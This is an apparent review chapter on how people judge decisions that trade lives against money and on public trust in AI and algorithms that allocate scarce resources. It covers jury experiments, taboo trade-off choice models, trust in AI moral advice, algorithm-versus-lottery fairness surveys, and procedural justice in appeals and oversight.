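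Viscusi surveyed 489 adults eligible for jury service for *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), and another 206 for a sequel. In the versions of the scenario discussed below, a carmaker could have prevented ten deaths by spending $40 million, or $4 million per life, on a safer electrical system. It decided against the change, people died, and courts awarded the families $800,000 in compensation. Participants said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much.

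| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

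Doing the analysis didn't protect the company, and valuing lives more highly made the award larger. Viscusi attributes the larger awards to anchoring, the tendency to adjust from whatever number one has just seen. Jurors want the penalty to outweigh the company's own figure, so a higher figure leads to a higher penalty.

The explanation in the last row reduced the awards, but only to the level for a company that had done no analysis. Jurors were told that the company had chosen "other design changes that might save more lives at less cost". That compares lives with lives, so it looks like the kind of reframing Tetlock describes. Three-quarters of the participants still wanted to punish the company.

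Viscusi thinks a company should not face punitive damages if it used an appropriate value of life and adopted every safety measure worth more than it cost. But the company in his story may not pass that test. The repair cost $40 million, which is more than the $30 million that ten lives were worth at the regulator's $3 million each, but less than the $70 million they were worth at the $7 million each that Viscusi uses to criticise General Motors. Jurors who thought the company should have made the repair therefore had some economic justification. This doesn't explain why the award rose with the value the company placed on a life, because the company made the same decision in every version of the story.

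### Why people want to reorder a ranking

Oregon's commissioners moved treatments by hand because the order looked wrong. Jonathan Baron and Peter Ubel reproduced this on a small scale in three web experiments, reported in *Revising a Priority List Based on Cost-Effectiveness* (2001). Participants judged how much good health treatments would do. The researchers combined each participant's answers with the treatments' costs, showed the participant the resulting list, and asked whether any treatment should move up or down.

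Participants wanted to move the more expensive treatments up. Suppose, with invented figures, that treatment A costs four times as much as treatment B, and a participant judges that it does twice as much good. The list puts B first. She notices that A does more good and wants to put it first. But by her own estimate, the money for one A would pay for four Bs, which together do twice as much good.

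Baron and Ubel's main explanation is that people looking at a list focus on the benefit and neglect the cost. Because people think saving a life matters more than saving money, the treatment that saves the life seems to belong at the top. Someone can make this mistake without holding any view about sacred values.

They also found that the judgments behind the list were distorted, because people tend to rate small benefits too close to large ones. This pushes cheap, minor treatments too far up the list. Participants wanted fewer changes when the questions were designed to reduce this distortion. So part of their wish to reorder the list was a reasonable response to its flaws, as Eddy argued about Oregon.

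### A penalty for trading lives for money

Ratings of outrage don't tell an official how much people would give up to avoid a taboo trade. To estimate that, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, asked Dutch adults to choose repeatedly between two health policies and fitted a formula to their choices. The formula gives each policy a score:

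V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + τI

Each x is a feature of the policy, such as the number of deaths or the monthly insurance premium, and each β is the weight people give to it. I is 1 if the policy has more deaths than the alternative but costs less, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative if people dislike trading lives for money. Conventional models leave out the last term. The chance that someone picks A over B is 1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A)), so the policy with the higher score is more likely to be chosen.

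In the first survey, 708 people each made 14 choices about which expensive medicines basic health insurance should cover. Covering fewer medicines meant lower premiums and more deaths. The researchers estimated separate penalties for policies that led to more deaths but cut premiums below their present level, and for policies that led to more deaths but raised premiums by less than the alternative.

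| | Conventional model | Model with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more deaths | −0.0399 | −0.0268 |
| €1 more per month | −0.0202 | −0.0467 |
| Penalty: more deaths, premium cut | | −0.9458 |
| Penalty: more deaths, smaller premium rise | | −0.4308 |

Smeele and colleagues use two policies as an illustration. Policy A cuts the premium by €5 a month and leads to 5,000 more deaths. Policy B raises the premium by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. With the weights in the right-hand column but no penalty, A scores −0.134 + 0.234 = 0.100 and B scores 0.268 − 0.701 = −0.433, so about 63% of people would choose A. With the penalty, A's score falls to −0.846 and about 40% would choose it.

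Dividing a weight by the weight on €1 converts it to euros. In the model with penalties, people would pay €0.57 a month to save 1,000 lives and €20.26 a month to avoid trading lives for a premium cut. The conventional model values saving 1,000 lives at €1.98, because it can only count the dislike of the trade as concern for each additional life.

The penalty of −0.9458 is suspiciously large. It counts for as much as 35,000 deaths, and it is the same whether a policy causes one extra death or thousands. Every question in this survey offered a choice between fewer deaths and a lower premium, so one of the two policies always carried a penalty. Some participants may have picked whichever policy led to fewer deaths, without paying much attention to how many fewer. That habit would also produce a penalty, and it looks more like Baron and Ubel's neglect of cost than like moral disgust.

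Smeele and colleagues also divided the participants into groups with similar patterns of choice. About 31% would pay €38.29 a month to avoid a premium cut that led to more deaths. Another 17% cared much more about premiums and would pay only €6.84. However, when a group appeared to like a taboo trade, the researchers set that group's penalty to zero because such a preference contradicted the theory. Their method therefore could not have revealed a group that approves of these trades.

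The second survey asked 691 people about raising premiums to make more donated organs fit for transplant. The average penalty was indistinguishable from zero. Only one group, about 16% of the sample, seemed to apply a penalty, and the evidence for it was weak. Smeele and colleagues suggest that transplantation may raise moral concerns so widely that a separate aversion no longer stands out. Because the two surveys' results differed, neither a planner nor someone who wants to build such a penalty into an AI system can apply the €20 from the insurance survey to another decision.

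### Mistakes, or judgments about the decision-maker

Viscusi thinks the jurors' reaction is a mistake that makes everyone less safe. In *Corporate risk analysis*, he describes the case of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. The company had decided against a new latch part that cost $0.50 per vehicle, and a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child, when they should compare the cost of changing every vehicle with the number of deaths the change would prevent. He suspects that General Motors stopped making these calculations for fear of such awards. Companies that do this may miss repairs that were worth making.

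Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who works on law, accepted Viscusi's results for the sake of argument but questioned his interpretation. Viscusi had attributed them partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that every participant knew about the accident, so this bias can't easily explain why some of them awarded more than others. The reason for the company's decision did vary. He thought cognitive bias might explain part of the result, but that jurors might also have a different idea of justice and blame from the one behind cost-benefit analysis.

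Viscusi's scenarios give some support to each side. In the versions with no analysis, the company thought there might be some risk but did not believe it would be significant. In the versions with an analysis, it had put a value on the expected deaths and still left the design unchanged. Many people, and many legal systems, think it worse to cause a death knowingly than through carelessness. The rise in the median award from $1 million to $3.5 million could reflect that view. If so, it is a judgment about the company's conduct, and teaching people economics would not change it.

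The rise in the penalty from $3.5 million to $10 million is harder to defend. Both companies knew about the deaths, and the one that received the larger penalty had valued lives almost four times as highly. A juror who cared about a company's character should have had a better opinion of that one. Anchoring explains this result well.

Tetlock and colleagues stress a different purpose. People may refuse even to consider certain trades in order to show that they can be relied on, and a refusal that looks stubborn to an economist may be a principled defence of a shared value. The best evidence for this comes from the two versions in which Robert saved Johnny instead of keeping the money. The child lives in both, at the same cost to the hospital, so participants who thought worse of Robert when he decided slowly were judging him, not miscounting the benefits. A director who nearly refused to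 save Johnny might refuse to save the next child, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust him.

But Robert, unlike a friend or a parent, manages a budget. We would be right to worry about a mother who thought hard about whether to give up her child's liver treatment to pay for a new kitchen. A director who never considers what else $1 million could buy for his patients is neglecting part of his job. People who judge him by the standards of family life may have misunderstood his duties. Researchers could explain those duties to participants, describe the other patients, and test whether participants still judged him more harshly for thinking longer.

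Baron and Ubel's results are the best evidence of error, because participants rejected lists built from their own judgments. But a participant might say on reflection that she cares about rescue more than her first answers showed. She would then have to accept that her preferred list does less good by her own estimates.

The dispute matters for what officials and courts should do. Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour that would stop plaintiffs from using a company's analysis against it if the company had followed the government's methods and values. This makes sense if the analysis only confuses jurors. But if jurors are entitled to punish a company more severely for knowing that people would die, the rule would keep relevant evidence from them. Teaching jurors the economist's approach may not work, because Viscusi (2002) reported an experiment in which mock jurors were unwilling or unable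 to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

### From hypothetical cases to real ones

MacCoun argues that a simulation can show that a bias exists but is unsuited to measuring how large it would be in a real trial. Viscusi's participants made awards that no company had to pay. They each decided alone, without hearing lawyers argue or having to persuade eleven other people, and discussion can raise or lower an award.

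The surveys about premiums have a similar weakness, because nobody's premium went up. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, tried to reduce it with a short script. In the script, they told people that hypothetical answers often differ from real choices and asked them to think about what else they could do with the money. The 651 participants came from the organ survey, so this is not an independent replication. Without the script, people would pay €3.72 a month to save 100 lives. With it, they would pay €0.93 less, or €1.33 less if they also got a question about the script.

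The one-paragraph script lowered the stated value of a life by at least a quarter. The lower figure may be closer to what people would really pay, but this can't be confirmed from the survey, because the participants who read the script didn't pay either. The script had no significant effect on the average penalty for taboo trades, which was near zero even without it.

The script did affect religious participants. Without it, they would pay €6.69 a month more than non-religious participants to avoid a taboo trade. The script reduced this gap to less than €2. In the insurance survey, however, the group with the strongest aversion was less religious than the largest group, so it is too early to say who will object most to a real policy.

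Experiments like Tetlock's also give people information that the public rarely has. Participants knew for certain that Robert had agonised, and for how long. Patients who are refused a treatment have to guess whether the decision-maker agonised from a letter, a published rule or a news story, and they may already distrust the hospital. A vignette also records only a first reaction, whereas anger at Oregon's list faded over several years as people found out how little it took away. And participants can say that Robert should lose his job with almost no effort, while the people who protested against the EPA's "senior discount" had to give up part of a day and travel to a hearing.

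## Experiments and surveys on letting an AI system decide

Participants in Tetlock's experiment judged Robert, the hospital director, partly by how long he hesitated, which they seem to have taken as a sign of his character. A computer program gives no such sign, so people have to judge it by what they already believe about machines and what they are told about the particular program.

### What people expect a machine to value

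Simon Myers and Jim Everett, psychologists at the University of Kent, studied whether people expect AI to be utilitarian and whether they trust it less if it is. The university's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises their four studies, which were published in 2025 and had 2,604 participants. Participants judged human and AI advisers on moral problems. Some advisers were utilitarian, either favouring harm to some people for the greater good (instrumental harm) or putting the welfare of many strangers ahead of people closer to home (impartial beneficence).

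The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that people trusted human advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. They trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, especially in dilemmas about direct harm, and they expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human one.

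A health service that let an AI system rank patients by QALYs would therefore face distrust of both AI and utilitarian decisions. Giving the ranking to a human committee would remove only the first, because people also trust human utilitarians less. Expecting AI to be utilitarian could also make people distrust a system that isn't. If a hospital programmed its system to always put emergencies first, patients might still assume that it was ranking them by QALYs.

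The results may not fully apply to public bodies. The heart patient in the earlier example dies because the money goes elsewhere, and nobody harms her as a way of helping the others. Her case is closer to impartial beneficence than to instrumental harm. Impartiality can look cold in a friend, but people expect it of an official, who would be corrupt if he favored his acquaintances. That should make a utilitarian health service easier to trust than a utilitarian adviser. However, a patient can't ignore the service's ranking the way she could ignore an adviser's recommendation.

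Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, studied 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still shifted their own moral judgments towards the advice of the AI they said they distrusted, and shifted more when the advice was deontological, meaning based on a duty or rule, such as never killing an innocent person. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), adds that people revised their judgments by similar amounts whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

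In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff similarly found that deontological advice reliably shifted participants' choices in nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, while utilitarian advice hardly did. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. In a second study, on everyday dilemmas, both selfish and altruistic advice changed people's decisions, and the AI was again as persuasive as the human.

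Utilitarian advice can persuade some audiences, though. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, about half the participants moved towards the utilitarian option after a robot or a human recommended it. Most of those cadets moved again after a second recommendation stressed protecting civilians. Many of the cadets advised by the robot questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "He only sees the end goal."

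If two pieces of advice can change someone's opinion twice in one session, the opinion is probably not very firm. So the shifts in these experiments are weak evidence that people would accept a utilitarian decision that made them worse off.

### Algorithms compared with lotteries, rules and people

Adviser experiments usually compare a machine with a person, but public bodies can also hold a lottery, apply a simple rule or help whoever asks. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, compared an algorithm with each of these options in a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents.

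The parents read about a school district that could not afford tutors for every pupil who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The district was considering replacing its existing method of choosing pupils with an algorithm that predicted who would repeat ninth grade. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to read about one of four existing methods. All the methods, including the algorithm, used family finances and school performance. Parents said whether the existing method or the algorithm was fairer, and then how sure they were.

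| Existing method | Parents who thought the algorithm fairer | Average rating (1 = existing method definitely fairer, 5 = algorithm definitely fairer) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% | 3.57 |
| Simple rule | 61% | 3.17 |
| Requests from parents | 56% | 3.07 |
| School counsellors' judgment | 54% | 3.12 |

Parents preferred the algorithm to all four alternatives, but only by a wide margin over the lottery. On the second measure, a score of 3 is neutral, and the averages for the other three comparisons are barely above it. The first question required parents to choose one method even if they saw little difference, which makes their preference for the algorithm look stronger than it was.

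In their written answers, parents mostly cared whether a method would find the pupils who needed help. One objected that "picking a lottery may miss a student that really needs it". Others thought assigning tutors by lottery was arbitrary and wasteful.

Some parents also misunderstood how the algorithm chose students. One wrote that it would choose "the students most likely to benefit", but it predicted who was likely to fail, and a pupil who is very likely to fail may gain little from a tutor. The designers of the British liver scheme had to treat need and benefit as two different rules. The parents' approval therefore doesn't show that they would accept a system that maximises benefit, because many of them may not have noticed the difference.

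Opinions also differed widely by education and politics. Among respondents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm fairer than requests from parents, compared with only 40% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The figure was 62% among liberals and 32% among conservatives. Poorer parents preferred a system of requests, although Johnson and Zhang had expected them to dislike it because schools tend to respond to confident, better-off families. Some parents wrote that an algorithm would overlook what a family knows about its own child. In every educational and political group, a majority thought the algorithm fairer than the simple rule (55% to 67%) and the lottery (at least 80%).

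*Resource allocation by algorithms* (2026), an experiment in the journal AI & Society, reached almost the opposite conclusion. More than 1,400 participants considered five ways of allocating five kinds of goods, and the paper's subtitle reports that "people prefer almost any alternative" to algorithms. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risk. In every country, a strong majority wanted a human to decide.

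### Why the results conflict

Johnson and Zhang randomly assigned the alternative that parents compared with the algorithm, so the gap between 81% and 54% must come from the difference in alternatives. A survey that compared algorithms only with lotteries would therefore suggest strong public support for algorithms. But the choice of alternative can't fully explain the difference between surveys, because the algorithm narrowly beat counsellors in Johnson and Zhang's survey and lost heavily to human deciders in Kaiser and colleagues' survey.

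The wording of the question may explain some of that gap. Johnson and Zhang asked which method was fairer, while Kaiser and colleagues asked who should decide. People often think that a machine would be more impartial than an official but still want the official to allocate scarce resources. These views are consistent, since a patient may want a doctor to decide because she thinks a computer would treat her exactly like everyone else.

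Experiments show that what people know about the machine also matters. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) compared attitudes to computer programs and hospital staff setting priorities among patients. People tended to favour the staff, but the preference reversed when they learned that the program performed better. Reminding people of human bias can also reverse it. So people prefer a human partly because they expect a human to do the job better.

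Participants in such a study can take the researchers' word for how well the program performs, but a real patient would hear it from the hospital that bought the program or the company that sold it. Everett and colleagues also distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, the belief that it is honest and follows moral norms, and argue that better performance alone may not increase moral trust. They point to autonomous weapons, which people distrust even though the weapons could be more efficient than soldiers. A program that sets priorities among patients without bias arguably performs better and is also morally better, which may be why Rolison and colleagues could change people's minds.

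Bad news about an algorithm can also change people's opinion of it. After the parents in Johnson and Zhang's survey made their choice, they read that the algorithm had been running for a year and had a flaw. It had no records for pupils who had moved from other districts, so it rated them as low need and never recommended a tutor for them. These pupils often came from poorer families. Most parents who had first called the algorithm fairer now said the district should not use it, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or little education.

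Most of these parents did not overlook the algorithm's bias once they were told about it, although many sociologists have warned that an algorithm's apparent objectivity makes people do so. However, the survey probably overstates how much this information changed their minds. Every parent read about the flaw, so there was no comparison group, and parents were first asked which method was fairer but later asked which one the district should use. They did not read about an equivalent failing in the counsellors or have the option of repairing the algorithm, whereas a real district could send pupils without records to a counsellor and keep the algorithm for everyone else.

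What is being allocated may matter too, since a pupil who misses out on a tutor is no worse off than before, whereas a patient who misses out on a liver may die. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, show how much opinion depends on the use. They asked 589 American adults about 100 ways to use or treat AI, from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each participant rated the acceptability of 12 of these from 1 to 7. Participants also marked whether each use was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited someone, and whether it reduced accountability.

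The five descriptions together predicted the average acceptability of a use very accurately. People who dislike a use might tick everything bad about it, so the researchers averaged the ticks of those who accepted a use with the ticks of those who rejected it, and the prediction still held. This suggests why people might answer differently about tutoring and transplants. An algorithm that allocates tutors seems beneficial and not very risky. If it allocated livers, people would see more risk and care more about whom to hold responsible for a mistake.

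But high stakes do not always turn people against AI. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 172 lay people in the UK. About 69% found it acceptable for AI to allocate livers. Respondents valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy or reasons they could follow. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. Respondents also judged the idea in general, without being told which patients would drop down the list. Boston's parents likewise approved of later school starts in general, but withdrew their approval when they saw the timetable.

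*Resource allocation by algorithms* varied the good being allocated, and its subtitle is a general conclusion, so the kind of good is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement with Johnson and Zhang. To isolate the effect of the good, researchers could ask the same people about allocating tutors and livers, with the same alternatives and description of the algorithm.

Differences between samples are the explanation with the least evidence behind it. They could in principle matter a great deal, because Johnson and Zhang would have reported a large majority for the algorithm over parents' requests if they had asked only graduates, and a majority against it if they had asked only people without any college education. But most earlier studies of algorithms recruited volunteers online, and such samples usually contain too few conservatives. Johnson and Zhang's figures suggest that this should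 make algorithms look more popular than they are, so it can't easily explain why a study would find opposition to them.

Trust in AI also differs between countries. Everett and colleagues cite a review in which average trust ran from about 47 out of 100 in Spain to about 80 in Malaysia. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 30,994 people in 35 countries to study why willingness to hand socially important roles to AI varies. Such comparisons are rough, because people in different countries may use the same rating scale differently. The parents in Johnson and Zhang's study were all American, and they answered in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accept more uses of it, so parents' answers may have changed since then. But people who already approved of AI may also have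 been quicker to try it.

### Who gains from the decision

Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, asked 1,602 people in Germany about the allocation of scarce COVID-19 vaccines. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision and whether teachers or prisoners came first. People who wanted the chosen group to have priority thought the decision more legitimate, and the researchers detected no difference in this link between the human and the algorithm.

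This makes legitimacy surveys harder to use, because respondents who were supposed to judge whether the decision was legitimate were partly reporting whether they liked the result. If a health service replaced its committee with an algorithm and approval went up, it would have to check whether the algorithm had also changed who got treated.

An experiment with money had a similar result. The University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots research reveals people prefer AI to make decisions* describes a study in which either a human or an algorithm could redistribute income between people. Participants preferred the algorithm, but their ratings of the decisions depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness. They tolerated reasonable departures from their ideal but reacted very badly to decisions that fitted none of the established principles of fairness.

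That last finding could be a serious problem for a system that maximises QALYs. If it treated 200 sore feet instead of a heart patient, the patient's family would look for a familiar principle behind the decision. Deciding by need would clearly put the heart patient first, and treating everyone equally might mean drawing lots. The only principle that supports treating the feet is that more total health is better, and the experiment does not show whether people would see that as a kind of fairness. If they don't, making the system more accurate will not help much, because they object to its aim.

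People judge an AI system's decision more favourably when it benefits them. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to call an AI's unfair decision unjust if they gain from it. They also cite research in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars protected passengers like themselves than when they protected pedestrians. A utilitarian system will often disappoint people because it gives nobody's interests extra weight. Surveys whose respondents have no stake in the decision will not measure this effect.

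### What people say and what they do

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to somebody, from reliance, acting on their advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people's reliance on advisers often does not match their trust in them.

The first study used small, everyday dilemmas between selfishness and generosity. An AI language model wrote all the advice, though some participants believed it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI, but advice attributed to the philosopher changed their minds no more than advice attributed to the AI. In the second study, participants first interacted with a real language model set up to give either sensible or irrelevant answers. Neither the model's earlier performance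 nor how trustworthy participants judged it to be affected how much its later advice persuaded them.

The third study varied the reasons given for the advice. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and accept it if it seems good enough. The dilemmas were minor, and people may be more careful about a decision that could kill someone.

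People's opinion of the advice can also differ from their opinion of the adviser. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared two sets of answers to readers' problems from the New York Times column The Ethicist, the columnist's own and those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The 187 judges included lay people, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy. The judges found the two sets about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose. Myers and Everett's participants would presumably have said they trusted the columnist more.

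These gaps matter most when an AI system advises an official. In the experiments, people who distrusted an adviser still moved towards its advice, so surveys in which doctors say they are wary of AI give little evidence that they will check its recommendations. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* adds that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone-strike task in which participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI had helped them. To find out whether doctors check a system's recommendations, a hospital would have to give them some that it knew to be wrong and count how many they rejected.

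Advice that changes people's minds may not change what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people liked the AI's advice better, but neither the AI nor the human changed their behaviour when the choices had real consequences for them. The judgments in the other advice experiments had no consequences for participants, so they may overstate how much influence an AI adviser would have. People also often say that they trust an AI system and then don't use it. Everett and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence that the public accepts it.

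People on a transplant list can't show distrust by choosing another system, but they can complain, appeal or go to a newspaper. None of the experiments above measured whether people would do any of these. Donors can also refuse to donate. In the British survey about livers, roughly 73% of respondents said that the use of AI would not make them less likely to donate their organs. Some of the others might refuse, which would lead to more deaths, or they might never think about it again. NHS Blood and Transplant could look for a similar effect by checking whether families became less willing to consent to donation after 2018, when a computed score began to allocate most livers. The first two years would be the most useful, because in 2020 the pandemic began and England started to presume consent unless people had opted out.

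## Evidence on procedures: explanation, appeal and public participation

A hospital can change its procedures without changing its ranking rule, budget or software. It can hear patients before it decides, give reasons to those it turns down, or have a doctor review a refusal. If the same patients get treatment either way, any rise in approval must come from the procedure.

### A chance to speak

Psychologists began to study how procedures affect perceptions of fairness in the 1970s, using mock trials. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people thought a hearing was fairer when the two sides controlled the presentation of evidence, even though a judge still made the decision. Tom Tyler later interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts. People who felt officials had treated them fairly were more willing to obey the law, including those who had received an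 unfavorable outcome.

This "voice" effect has two proposed explanations. Thibaut and Walker thought people want a say because it gives them some control over the result. The heart patient, for example, could use a hearing to dispute her survival estimate. Tyler and Allan Lind thought being heard also shows people that the authority respects them, so the patient might value a hearing even if it had no chance of saving her.

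In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tried to test whether people value having a say because it can influence the decision or for its own sake. An experimenter set students a target for some routine work. Some students could comment before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still thought it fairer than did those who could not comment. Both explanations therefore have some support, although setting a target for a few minutes of dull work is very different from deciding who receives a liver transplant.

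Political scientists who study American courts doubt that procedure matters as much as Tyler thought, because people who disagree with a ruling tend to think less of the court. But a 1996 review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result. That is encouraging for a health service, since the patients it refuses are the most likely to complain.

### Job seekers and the right to appeal

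If people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when mistakes are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this on 1,919 Americans looking for work. Each person made eight choices between two AI hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

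| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides on the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections again on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
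| The system comes with a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. They could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction. If an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections, it would reverse the rejections of 5 out of 100 qualified applicants at the lower error rate and 15 at the higher one. People who cared only about mistakes should therefore value it three times as much at the higher rate.

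The size of the effect is also hard to explain by the correction of mistakes alone. Cutting errors by 20 points was worth 28.5 percentage points, or about 1.4 for each point of error. At that rate, when the system wrongly rejects 10%, an appeal that reversed every mistake should be worth at most about 14 percentage points. Job seekers valued the appeal at roughly that much or slightly more, although nobody had told them how well it worked.

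This looks like good evidence that people value an appeal for its own sake, but there are other possible explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may doubt whether appeals work at a company that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Also, to value an appeal by the mistakes it corrects, participants had to combine two rows of a table in their heads, eight times, and they may not always have done so. Someone who instead picked the system with more good features would produce the same flat result, even if she wanted appeals only for practical reasons.

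The findings on human involvement also fit the error-correction account poorly. People preferred a human decision-maker by 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest, though this decline disappeared under a different statistical model. They also preferred, by 3 points, that the AI make suggestions rather than screen applicants first. This preference did not grow as errors became more common, even though a human can't rescue applicants the AI has already screened out.

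Although everyone can agree that an employer who rejects a qualified applicant has made a mistake, a health service that refuses the heart patient under its QALY rule may not have made one. An appeal could correct a bad estimate of her survival, but if the estimate was right, she will lose again. To help her, the appeal panel would need the power to question the rule or make an exception, and somebody else would then go without treatment. The job seekers read nothing about what an appeal costs or whom it delays.

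Job applicants, unlike transplant patients, can also go elsewhere. Having no alternative might make patients care more about being heard, or they might care so much about surviving that procedure hardly matters. Researchers could test this by offering people on a waiting list the same kind of choice, in which an appeal takes a stated number of days and has a stated chance of moving another patient down the list.

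### Oversight and the importance of the decision

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin had 294 Americans rate short descriptions of decisions made by a computer program. Another 305 people rated the same decisions made by humans. The decisions ranged from which potholes a city repairs to which services a patient receives under Medicare or Medicaid. Every description included an error rate, from 10% to 50%. Participants rated their agreement that the decision was legitimate from −100 to +100.

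People thought computer decisions less legitimate when more was at stake. The average was +2 for potholes, −11 for health services and −13 for parole. The procedure made a larger difference:

| What people read about the organisation | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| It uses a program and has hired a professional to oversee the decision | +8.9 |
| It uses a program and notifies citizens | −3.9 |
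| It uses a program, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.4 |
| Humans make the decision | −8.7 |

Waldman and Martin found that oversight helped most where the decision mattered most, the opposite of what they had expected. An overseer added about 13 points for health services and 19 for parole, compared with notice alone. The gain for potholes was indistinguishable from zero.

Each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered a program's rating by about 11 points, while adding an overseer to a program with no notice or oversight raised its rating by 34 points. So people rated an overseen program that was wrong 40% of the time about as highly as an unsupervised one that was wrong 10% of the time. The description of each program fixed its error rate, so the overseer did not reduce errors, and participants were not told what the overseer was allowed to do.

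Part of the 34 points probably comes from the wording. A sentence stating that an organisation neither notifies citizens nor provides oversight sounds like an accusation, and most real notices contain no such statement. The gap between oversight and notice is a safer guide, and is about as large as the effect of a 10-percentage-point change in the error rate. The low score for human decisions doesn't show that people would rather have a program decide, because those descriptions never mentioned an overseer.

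Other experiments on human review have had conflicting results. According to Wang and colleagues, Yurrita and others found in 2023 that people facing a loan decision valued explanations and the ability to contest the result, but that adding a human supervisor did not make the decision seem fairer. The results may depend on the human's role, since a supervisor can approve everything, while a person who makes the decision has to take responsibility for it. In another lending study, by Lyons and others, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out.

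A survey can easily leave out how quickly appeals are decided, and quick appeals are hard to provide in practice. *FairCare Verification* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal for regulating AI in Medicaid, opens with an imagined wheelchair user whose appeal takes so long that her condition worsens before a human sees it. An experiment that recorded only whether a right of appeal existed would have counted hers in the insurer's favour.

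Explanations seem to help too, possibly in part by reassuring people about mistakes. Nussberger and others also found that people rated an explanation less important as accuracy rose, though they valued one at every level of accuracy. This finding fits the error-correction account better than the results on appeals do.

### Which rules people call fair

People can also judge the allocation rule itself. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America to imagine that they belonged to an ethics committee. Each participant decided ten cases in which two patients would almost certainly die without a ventilator and only one ventilator was available. The patients' details varied at random, and in the last five cases participants could choose to draw lots. They then rated eight rules from 1 (not fair at all)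 to 6 (very fair).

| Who gets the ventilator first | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| Patients most likely to survive | 5.0 |
| The youngest | 4.4 |
| Those who suffer most | 4.2 |
| Those with the best quality of life after recovery | 3.8 |
| People likely to help others in future, such as parents | 3.7 |
| People who have helped others, for instance by getting vaccinated | 3.3 |
| Whoever arrived first | 3.3 |
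| Whoever wins a lottery | 2.4 |

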